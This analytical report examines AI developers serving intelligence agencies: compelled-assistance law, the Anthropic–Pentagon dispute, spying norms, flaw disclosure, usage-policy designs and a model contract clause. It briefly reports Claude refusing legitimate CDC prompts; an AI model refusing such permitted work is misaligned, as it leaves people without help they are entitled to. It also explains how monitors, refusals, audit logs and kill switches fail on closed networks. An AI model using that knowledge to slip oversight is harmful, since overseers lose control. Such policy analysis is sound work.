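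There is no public proof that the June order was punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. Mythos is unusually good at breaking into computers, so officials had a plausible security reason to worry about who could use it. But Miller & Chevalier noted that in this period the government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon knows that another department can stop its foreign sales overnight.

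### Laws that compel help

**Surveillance law** compels a narrow kind of help. Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can direct a company to provide the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect a foreign target's communications, and to keep the collection secret. The government pays the company's costs, and the company can't be sued for complying. Congress widened the range of companies covered in April 2024, after the surveillance courts ruled that one type of company, reportedly data centre operators, didn't have to help. Congress exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

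An order to a developer that keeps its users' chats would cover a target's messages, much as in PRISM. It wouldn't entitle the NSA to analyse those messages with the developer's model or to make the developer's engineers write intrusion tools. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but existing orders remain in force until March 2027.

American courts have never settled whether the government can make a technology company write new software. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the locked iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to create a version of its operating system without some security features. It refused, arguing among other things that code is speech and that the government can't compel speech. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case. An order to remove a model's refusals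 would raise the same dispute, because the developer might have to retrain the model to do something the company considers wrong.

Some allies have clearer powers. Britain can secretly order a company to keep the technical ability to hand over data. In February 2025, after reports of such an order, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud storage. Apple avoided building a way for the British government to access encrypted data, but British customers lost that encryption.

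The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses the act in peacetime to put its orders first, contrary to Rostoum's claim that the government can invoke it only during a crisis.

It is much less certain that the act could make Anthropic remove its safeguards. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without those safeguards and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could answer that the product is the model itself, and that a company can't get around the act by writing restrictions into its contracts. The government never carried out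 the threat, so no court has had to decide.

Government **access before release** is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month Commerce made Anthropic withdraw its two models, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

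Early access to a model can also help an intelligence agency find software flaws before the software's owners do. Government testers may have a good safety reason to look for the same flaws, so a developer would need to know which agencies take part in the testing and whether they must report what they find.

### What a developer can refuse, and the price

| What the government wants | Can an American developer refuse? | Possible price |
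|---|---|---|
| To buy a model, have it adapted or borrow engineers | Yes | Lost contracts and a supply-chain risk designation |
| A contract for "all lawful uses" | Yes | The same, as happened to Anthropic |
| A priority order under the Defense Production Act | Only on limited grounds | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine for a wilful refusal |
| A foreign target's chats under Section 702 | Only if the secret court agrees | Contempt of court, with fines like the $250,000 a day that Yahoo faced |
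| An end to foreign access to a model | No, though it can seek a licence or sue | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation |
| Access to a model before release | Officially yes | A delayed release or an export order |

Under American law, a developer can refuse most of the help that raises the hardest moral questions. No surveillance statute requires it to place engineers inside the NSA, build a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, or search for flaws in a foreign ministry's software. The main uncertainty is whether the government could compel such work under the Defense Production Act, which covers services as well as goods.

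A developer that refuses can lose far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but people familiar with the dispute told Axios that staying on the blacklist could cost the company tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. These anonymous estimates are rough, and some of the sources wanted the two sides to make a deal. Still, blacklisting can easily cost more than the original contract, because other Pentagon contractors have to keep the product out of the Pentagon's systems and may find it simpler to drop it altogether.

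Anthropic could absorb the cost because it had many other customers. It also had an unusually strong bargaining position. Insiders told Axios that rival models might need months to match Claude for military work, and some officials wanted to keep using it. A start-up that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would have had neither advantage, and might not have survived the five months between the designation and the August ruling.

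## Could AI weaken the informal limits on spying?

Treaties and customary law leave most espionage unregulated, but governments still spy on each other less than they could. This is partly because they fear retaliation and partly because their agencies can't read everything they could collect. A developer that supplies an agency with AI may weaken both limits, even if every operation it supports is lawful.

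### Limits without a treaty

*Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*, by Masters and the CIA veteran Jack Devine, describes an understanding between American and Russian intelligence that dates from roughly the Stalin era. Under these "Moscow rules", as Devine remembers them, the two services did not attack each other physically, counterfeit each other's currency or meddle in each other's internal politics. Officers caught spying under diplomatic cover were usually sent home. According to the US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987), host governments publicly expelled 57 Soviet officials for espionage and related activities in 1985 and 19 in 1986. The true numbers were higher, because many governments kept expulsions quiet.

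When the FBI arrested a retired Russian officer on a business trip in 1996, the Russian Foreign Ministry reminded Washington of an unwritten agreement that neither side would kill the other's spies or put them on trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Honor Among Spies*. The agreement protected officers but not the local people they recruited. The Soviet Union executed several of its own citizens after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed them.

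Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, denied that any such etiquette existed. "There was only one rule: to win," he said, as quoted in Intel Today's *The Spying Game* (2020). Devine thinks that Russia under Vladimir Putin has abandoned most restraints, and cites the poisoning of the former double agent Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. But Skripal was Russian, and Devine knew of no confirmed case of Russia assassinating CIA staff. So the narrowest form of the rule, against killing the other side's officers, seems to have lasted better than the rest.

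Governments have a practical reason to keep spying within bounds. Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, examined 174 operations that became public. Ten did major damage to relations between the two countries, 16 did moderate damage, and the rest had minor or negligible effects. The worst reactions tended to follow violence, material damage (including by hacking), covert interference, or operations that affected national leaders personally. Governments settle many other cases privately, and Taylor could not study those, but the pattern suggests that states tolerate the theft of information and punish spies mainly when they go beyond it.

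### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

On September 25, 2015, U.S. President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping made an informal limit on spying explicit when they announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* quotes the White House's fuller wording, which covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement therefore did not cover stealing fighter aircraft plans for a country's own air force.

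The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Washington think tank, calls this the first time a Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. The G20 countries made a similar commitment later that year.

Chinese break-ins did fall, but the fall started too early for the understanding to have caused it. The security company FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures of more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, including the 2014 indictment of five army officers.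 FireEye mostly saw its own customers' networks, so some hackers may just have become better at hiding.

After the announcement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Whether these break-ins violated the promise depends on what China did with any files they took. Several groups looked for navigation technology, which a navy and a shipbuilder could both use.

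By 2018 American officials thought China was violating the understanding. Rob Joyce of the NSA said so publicly but added that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*, published by an Australian think tank, found "fairly limited evidence" of blatant violations and said the ambiguous wording made violations hard to prove. The Strategist's later *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* reported that commercial spying worldwide had returned to its earlier level and then tripled between 2017 and 2022. That count relies on public reports, which probably became more common over the same period. The understanding most likely reinforced a decline already under way, and its effect faded within a few years.

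### What the UN norm covers

The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), which included American, Chinese and Russian officials, recommended that states not use hacking to damage other countries' critical infrastructure. The recommendation is voluntary and, as quoted in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), applies to activity that breaks a state's international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use. It therefore doesn't cover a spy who enters a power company's network and only looks around.

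Governments also haven't agreed on what counts as critical infrastructure. Just Security notes that the American list has 16 sectors and includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios. States can now argue about such questions in a permanent forum, the UN's Global Mechanism on the security of information technology. It held its first substantive session in July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the mechanism's working groups for December 7 to 11.

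### When reading costs almost nothing

The cost of analysts' time protects most people from foreign spies, though no government ever agreed to this limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign city has a million residents who each send 20 messages a day, and that an agency can intercept all 20 million. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year and can read 1,000 messages a day, 200 analysts would cost $30 million a year and could follow 10,000 residents, or 1 percent of the city. Reading everything would take 20,000 analysts and cost $3 billion a year.

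Now suppose that a language model can read 10,000 short messages for a dollar. Reading the whole city's messages would cost $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, which is less than the cost of five analysts. If the model flags the most suspicious 1 percent, the 200 analysts receive 200,000 messages a day, as many as they could read before. The agency can now watch a million people instead of 10,000 without hiring anyone.

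Most of the flagged messages would be innocent. If the city had 50 real plotters who each sent one incriminating message a day, and the model caught every message, the other 199,950 flagged messages would still waste analysts' time and expose someone's private life. An agency that can follow only 10,000 people needs a reason to pick each of them, but one that can follow everybody can collect first and look for reasons later, as Unit 8200's officers reportedly did with their archive of Palestinian phone calls.

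The savings also help small agencies. A country with 50 analysts could attempt surveillance that once required a service the size of the NSA, so more governments would spy on more people. Interception, storage and chips still cost money, and some countries will not be able to afford them, but these costs do not force an agency to be as selective about its targets as a shortage of analysts did.

### Spying that looks like sabotage

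In 2020 investigators discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers received the code, and the intruders broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They appear to have copied information and destroyed nothing. But the same access could have let them delete files or shut systems down, and at first the victims couldn't know whether they would.

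The group American officials call Volt Typhoon raised the opposite suspicion. In February 2024 the United States and its Five Eyes partners warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The hackers mostly used tools already installed on the victims' computers. The American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis, partly because the targets had little worth stealing. China denied involvement. Even if the agencies were right, the hackers had not clearly violated the UN norm, because they had not yet damaged anything.

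The agencies inferred the purpose from the choice of target, and AI could make that inference less reliable. A government that spends weeks of skilled work breaking into a water company presumably wants something specific, but if software can do it with little human effort, the government may break in just to see what is there. Damaging pumps or turbines also used to require engineers who understood them. If a model can supply some of that knowledge, an agency could turn a spying operation into sabotage much faster.

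The victim would then have good reason to assume the worst. This applies to American operations too. Chinese officials who discovered the NSA testing their networks with Mythos would have no way to verify that the agency only wanted to read files. Governments react most strongly to damage, so a break-in meant only for spying could provoke the response they normally reserve for an attack.

### Harder to trace, except for the developer

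Investigators identify hackers largely by their habits and mistakes. FireEye's analysts look at the hackers' tools, servers and working hours, and at language settings left in the code. An AI agent can write new tools for each operation, work around the clock and leave comments in any language.

Hackers can already mislead investigators without AI. American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence service used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*). Investigators can also reach the wrong conclusion on their own. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

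AI also gives investigators one new source of evidence. When hackers use a model on a developer's servers, the developer can see what they asked for, which is how Anthropic linked several operations in 2026 to particular governments. Developers don't get this evidence when hackers run an open-weight model themselves, and usually don't when an agency uses a model on a classified network. American developers are therefore likely to expose many more Russian and Chinese operations than American ones, and other governments may come to see the developers' reports as one side's propaganda.

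### Developers as targets

Foreign agencies have begun to treat AI developers much as they treat governments. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that foreign states might pressure employees after they joined.

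Spies would want AI developers' models even if no developer worked for an intelligence agency, but a developer that supplies an agency gives them more reasons to break in. A foreign service that got inside the developer might learn what the agency can do, or tamper with a model the agency relies on.

Serving an agency also weakens a developer's claim to protection under the 2015 understanding. China would be breaking its promise if it stole the weights of a purely commercial model to give to a Chinese company, but it could plausibly call it ordinary espionage to steal the weights of a model that the NSA uses to look for ways into Chinese networks. The developer's employees are in an uncertain position too, because the Moscow rules protected intelligence officers and no comparable custom covers an engineer who spends six months helping the NSA and then flies to a conference in Asia.

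### A model of mutual restraint

Game theory offers a simple way to see when a limit without a court or police force can last. Suppose two governments have agreed not to do something, such as steal for their own companies. In each round, say a year, each decides whether to keep the agreement or cheat. If one discovers that the other has cheated, both cheat in every later round. The result depends on five quantities:

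- *T* is what a government gains in a round by cheating while the other holds back
- *R* is what each gains when both hold back
- *P* is what each gains when both cheat
- *d*, the discount factor, is how much a government values next year's gains compared with this year's
- *q* is the chance in each round that the other side detects cheating

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. A government that cheats once gains *T* − *R* immediately. If the other side finds out, the cheater loses *R* − *P* in every later round, and those losses are worth *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) today. Since this happens only with probability *q*, restraint holds when

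*d* *q* (*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, cheating gains 2 now and costs 8 later if the other side detects it. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 0.25. If AI helped hackers cover their tracks and *q* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, both governments would do better by cheating. AI could also change the other quantities:

| Change | Why AI might cause it | Lowest *q* at which restraint holds |
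|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 |
| *T* rises to 6 | An agency can make use of everything it steals | 0.375 |
| *P* falls to 0 | Mutual hacking is more likely to end in sabotage | About 0.17 |
| *d* falls to 0.6 | Governments think that the next few years will decide who leads in AI | About 0.67 |

The third row is mildly encouraging because governments have more reason to keep an agreement when the alternative is worse. The last row is the most worrying. A government that expects a lasting advantage from winning soon will care much less about losing the other side's cooperation later, and better detection can't easily make up for that.

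The model has only two governments and no false alarms, so nobody ever retaliates by mistake. Baliga and colleagues modeled several possible attackers and a defender who sometimes misses an attack, detects one that never happened or blames the wrong country. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they become more aggressive too. If AI brings many more governments into large-scale spying, established powers such as Russia and China could find it easier to avoid blame for their own spying.

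In their model, better attribution doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does, but a defender who insists on too much certainty can weaken deterrence, because attackers know that doubtful cases will go unanswered.

The simple model also includes only one punishment, cheating in return. In 2015 the United States could hardly threaten to start stealing for its companies, since Obama said it didn't do that, so it threatened sanctions instead. And some restraint doesn't depend on the other side. Devine thinks American services have held back mainly because of US law, particularly after Congress exposed CIA assassination plots in the 1970s.

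### Who should hear about a flaw first?

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the NSA had urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This encryption relies on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses.

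The NSA is an awkward recipient for such a report because it both protects communications and eavesdrops on them. A weakness in encryption is especially valuable to an eavesdropper that has stored messages it couldn't read, because better encryption protects future messages but not copies already made. The NSA's public warning suggests that it put defence first, and there is no evidence that it has exploited the weaknesses. But an agency can urge everyone to adopt better encryption and still use the weaknesses to read messages it collected earlier.

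The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. The NSA runs the process's secretariat. The companies didn't say whether officials had used the procedure here. Keeping a flaw secret has caused serious harm before. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it lost control of the tool it had built to do so. In May 2017 hackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

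A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can privately tell the maker, who repairs it. No single maker can repair a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, so thousands of organisations have to replace the affected encryption themselves. Someone has to coordinate that work, and the US government is a reasonable choice because it publishes widely used encryption standards. The companies also had good reason to announce the weaknesses but withhold the methods, since defenders can start replacing their systems without knowing exactly how an attack works.

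Telling one government first, with no public deadline, is harder to defend. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long American agencies knew before everyone else. The Record reported that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, but that agency is part of GCHQ, which has the same two missions as the NSA. Other governments, including some whose agencies are the developers' customers, may reasonably ask when they would have been told.

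A developer could instead set a date for a public warning before telling any government, and inform standards bodies and defensive agencies in several countries at the same time. Every extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, so the group would have to be small and the deadline short. Speed also matters because a foreign laboratory may well find such weaknesses too, as two American developers did separately within months. An agency that kept a weakness secret would then be leaving its own country exposed.

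### Reasons to supply the agencies anyway

Better intelligence can make the world safer. Before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli intelligence had warnings but misread them. The analysts might have reconsidered if they had used a model to generate the case against their interpretation from the same reports. Spying also lets governments check whether others are keeping agreements, as they did with satellites for nuclear weapons agreements during the Cold War.

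Intelligence can support the limits on hacking by raising the chance that cheaters get caught. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group at work and warned the Americans about its intrusions. In the model above, operations like this increase *q*. But the argument works best for spying on other spies, and it doesn't justify reading a whole city's messages.

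AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The companies could warn the public about the cryptographic weaknesses only because they had looked for them. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders act on such warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own affected encryption in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule, but a small hospital or a poor country's tax office will probably take much longer.

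One developer's refusal may change little, since the NSA could turn to a competitor and Chinese and Russian agencies would keep spying anyway. But when a developer is months ahead, as Anthropic was with Mythos, even a temporary refusal would give defenders time to repair their systems. Refusal can also matter when only the developer knows about a flaw, since nobody else can decide who hears of it first.

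## How could a usage policy on intelligence work be written and enforced?

A developer that wants to serve intelligence agencies within limits has to write those limits down and check whether the agencies follow them. Most of the policies that developers have published or signed take one or more of five forms.

| Form | What it permits | How clear it is | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | No intelligence work | Very clear, until the developer makes exceptions | It blocks harmless work too, which creates pressure for exceptions |
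| Approved agencies | Whatever the named agencies do | Clear about the customer only | An approved agency takes on new work or shares results with others |
| Approved uses | Named tasks, such as translation | Fairly clear | The published list falls behind the real one |
| "All lawful uses" | Anything the customer's law allows | Clear to the agency's lawyers, but not to outsiders | The government changes or reinterprets the law |
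| Lawful use with fixed exceptions | Anything lawful except a few named uses | Clear in ordinary cases, vague near the exceptions | It permits every harm that nobody thought to list |

Anthropic's public usage policy comes close to banning intelligence work outright. It forbids tracking people through "analysis of previously collected data", which is much of what an analyst does with an archive of intercepts. According to a 2025 Semafor report summarised by Gizmodo, the policy frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and one official complained that Anthropic was passing moral judgement on their work. Rules written for the public can also obstruct agencies that do no spying. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused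 some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic's 2024 exception for foreign intelligence analysis combined a list of permitted uses with a list of agencies that *Expanding access to Claude for government* described as "carefully selected". The published list of uses soon became outdated. According to the California court's order, by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

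"All lawful uses" has become the Pentagon's standard. Its May 2026 agreements for classified networks allow "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". More than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive not to allow classified work. The standard suits an agency because its staff already know the law and don't have to learn each supplier's rules. But as *All Lawful Use* points out, the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself, so it partly sets its own limits.

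Fixed exceptions avoid that problem only if they aren't changed case by case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Even so, requiring a call would be a poor arrangement for both sides, because a commander can't count on someone answering, and the limit would hold only if the person who answered enforced it. A contract could instead define in advance which emergencies qualify for an exception and require a report afterwards.

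### OpenAI's principles

The fullest published policy is OpenAI's set of principles for national security work, released on July 8, 2026. David Kris, who once led the Justice Department's national security division, helped run the drafting, and the company held listening sessions with its staff. The principles also apply to OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI gives priority to the United States, whose law binds it, and then to American allies. But it writes that "alliance or partner status is not enough on its own", because some important American partners aren't very democratic. It will also consider a partner's protection of individual rights, the strength of its laws and oversight, and the risk of the particular project. Under these criteria, OpenAI could reject the Emirati agency behind Project Raven, but it could also accept it, since strategic alignment "may matter" and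 no factor has a minimum score. Each use by an approved partner must also satisfy the other principles, and OpenAI may suspend or end the partnership if the partner persistently departs from them. OpenAI doesn't explain what the United States would have to do to lose its priority.

There are four kinds of use that OpenAI will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions about a person without human judgement and accountability
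- the use of force without human judgement and accountability
- evading the law or official oversight

The second of these affects intelligence agencies more than it first seems to, because OpenAI applies it to automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance. A model could suggest targets for Section 702 surveillance, but a person would have to decide whether each one qualified. OpenAI wants that human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". With hundreds of thousands of targets a year, an agency would be tempted to let analysts approve the model's suggestions in batches. The fourth item should stop an agency from using the model to write a misleading application to the surveillance court.

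OpenAI does not "categorically exclude" intelligence operations, so it has to judge each one by its purpose, context and intended effects, which are the facts an agency is least willing to share with a supplier.

OpenAI's principles largely don't prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners abroad, because the surveillance ban is only domestic. The bans on retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and on inferring sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them, are in the same item and also apply only domestically. An American agency that recorded every phone call in a foreign city would clearly break the principles only if it violated American law or committed what OpenAI calls "gross violations of human rights".

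OpenAI also doesn't say who would decide cases. It promises "a set process" but gives no deadline or right of appeal. It expects its decisions to become precedents over time, "like a common law system". Common-law judges usually publish their reasons and hear both sides, and a higher court can overrule them. OpenAI plans to share its precedents inside the company and announce any resulting changes to the principles, but nobody in the process represents the people under surveillance.

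A closer comparison is the secret court that supervises American surveillance, which usually hears only from the government. In 2015 Congress required the government to review that court's significant opinions for publication and made it easier for outside lawyers to argue against the government there. OpenAI could copy both reforms by publishing short summaries of its decisions that leave out the agency and the operation, and by appointing someone to argue for the people affected.

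### What a developer can see

A developer's ability to enforce its policy depends mainly on who runs the computers. When the developer runs the model in its own cloud, every prompt passes through its servers, though it may have promised a business customer not to read them. In a government cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs the model in data centres reserved for government customers, and the developer sees only what the contract allows.

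On a closed classified network, the developer may see nothing of how its model is used. The best evidence comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which described Anthropic's Claude Gov using facts the government didn't dispute. A monitor gives prompts a risk score but can't block them, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The installed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before use. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". The California judge called the usage policy for Pentagon work a "purely contractual limit".

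OpenAI argues that its cloud arrangement with the Pentagon makes its limits easier to enforce, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. The court's findings support that criticism in the case of Claude Gov. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because the Pentagon has withheld the part of OpenAI's contract that covers oversight.

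| Tool | Developer's own cloud | Government cloud | Closed classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can check compliance | It can check only what the agency shares | It rarely learns of a breach |
| Misuse classifiers | They flag or block requests | They work if the contract lets the developer run them | They may only keep scores that the developer can't see |
| Model refusals | They work, and the developer can adjust them | They work | They work until the agency gets a different model |
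| Audit logs | The developer holds them | The agency or cloud company usually holds them | The agency holds them |
| Cleared staff | Seldom needed | They can look into flagged requests | They may see the work but can't freely report it |
| Inspectors general | They can ask for the developer's records | They can read the agency's logs | They can read the agency's logs |
| Termination | It ends access at once | It ends access if the cloud company cooperates | It stops new models, but the agency's copy still runs |

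Refusals are the only technical control that the developer can send with the model onto a closed network, but they can also be used against the developer. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The majority wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California judge's findings don't rule out such manipulation, because a developer can train a limit into its next model before delivering it.

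A developer could address fears of hidden limits by listing in the contract every kind of request the model will refuse and supplying test prompts so that the agency can confirm the list. The Pentagon might still dislike the refusals, since it asked OpenAI for a model with very few, but a limit the agency had agreed to and tested would be hard to call sabotage. Public statements so far are less specific. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its standards for commercial models are designed to prevent them from facilitating mass domestic surveillance, which leaves it unclear how a model adapted for an agency behaves.

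**Audit logs** are most useful to people who have the legal right to read them. Inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside government agencies and report to Congress, can often see records that a supplier can't. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises these overseers $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that show them what an official asked a model, what the model answered and which other programs it used. The overseers would keep the findings without sharing them with OpenAI.

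The plan gives the evidence to people who can judge it, but an inspector general mainly checks whether an agency obeyed the law and its own rules. An agency could break its promise to OpenAI without doing anything the inspector considers improper, and OpenAI would never know. The overseers would also be using OpenAI's money and tools to examine OpenAI's product, although OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

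**Cleared staff** may notice misuse that no classifier would catch, but secrecy law limits whom they can tell, and the agency can end their access. Their questions can also be held against a supplier. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon cited an unnamed executive who, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told it that the company had no objection. If the government treats questions as a sign of hostility, suppliers' engineers will stop asking them.

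**Termination** works slowly on a closed network because the agency keeps a working copy, though that copy will fall behind as newer models come out. The government may also not accept a quick exit. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the six-month phase-out.

### Vague policies and secret contracts

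Shoker, who gave feedback on OpenAI's military policies while she worked there, illustrates their vagueness with a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. The trial reportedly used OpenAI's open models to turn spoken orders into digital commands. A spokesperson said any such use had to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker could read the policy as allowing or forbidding this use, depending on whether a voice tool inside a weapon system counts as part of the weapon. When employees of AI companies asked her whether "lawful purposes" was a strong enough limit, she told them it depended on whether they trusted their leaders to respond well if something went wrong.

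Outsiders have even less information. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of its Pentagon contract. EFF noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the first version of the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". He improved it within days, after employees and users read the published terms and protested.

That episode is a good argument for publishing such clauses. A rule against monitoring Americans would not reveal any operation, although a very detailed list of permitted uses might give an adversary clues about the targets and methods that agencies have to hide. Developers may also want vague wording because models change quickly, but they could set an early expiry date instead.

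### A model clause

A contract clause that tried to avoid these faults might read:

1. **Customer.** Only the named agency may use the model, and only for its own work.
2. **Purpose.** The agency may use the model to detect or prevent armed attack, terrorism, sabotage, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and spying by other states. It may not use the model for commercial advantage or to suppress dissent in any country.
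3. **Target.** The agency may target foreign governments, armed groups, and people whom it has specific, written grounds to believe work for them. It may not target anyone of any nationality for their journalism, legal work or political activity. It may target people in its own country only with a court order.
4. **Method.** The agency may translate, search and analyse material it already holds. It needs separate approval to look for flaws in a computer system without the owner's permission, or to recruit a person. It may not use threats, or break into the networks of a government that the developer has agreed to help defend.
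5. **Oversight.** A senior official outside the unit that wants the work must give that approval in writing. The agency keeps a record of every prompt, output and use of other software for five years, and opens it to its inspector general.
6. **Reporting.** Every six months the agency tells the developer's cleared reviewers how many approvals it gave, of what kind, and which breaches it found. The developer publishes the number of breaches.
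7. **Expiry.** These terms end after one year, or earlier if the agency gains new legal powers or installs a more capable model. Unless both sides renew them, the agency deletes its copy within six months.

An agency would probably object most to the last term, because it would lose a tool in the middle of its work if the talks failed. The six months give it time to change suppliers. On a closed network, the developer would have to take the agency's word for both the deletion and the reports.

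### Four requests

Suppose an American agency makes four requests. Anthropic's public policy appears to forbid the first three, and the fourth too if the recruiter hides who he is. The results vary more under the other forms of policy.

| Request | Analysis only, as in Anthropic's 2024 exception | "All lawful uses" | OpenAI's principles | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an adversary ministry's intercepted cables | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for the listed purposes |
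| Find a flaw in an ally's phone network | Forbidden | Allowed if American law permits it | Not excluded | Unclear |
| Profile a foreign journalist | Unclear | Allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | Not excluded if she lives abroad | Forbidden, unless she seems to work for a government |
| Draft approaches to recruit a source | Forbidden | Allowed | Not excluded | Allowed with approval and without threats |

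Even with the cables, the easiest case, the agency can't sort the material by purpose until the model has translated it. A foreign ministry writes about troop movements and trade talks in the same week, often in the same cable. The clause doesn't settle whether the agency may keep the paragraphs about trade. It could require the agency to delete them, but someone would already have read them.

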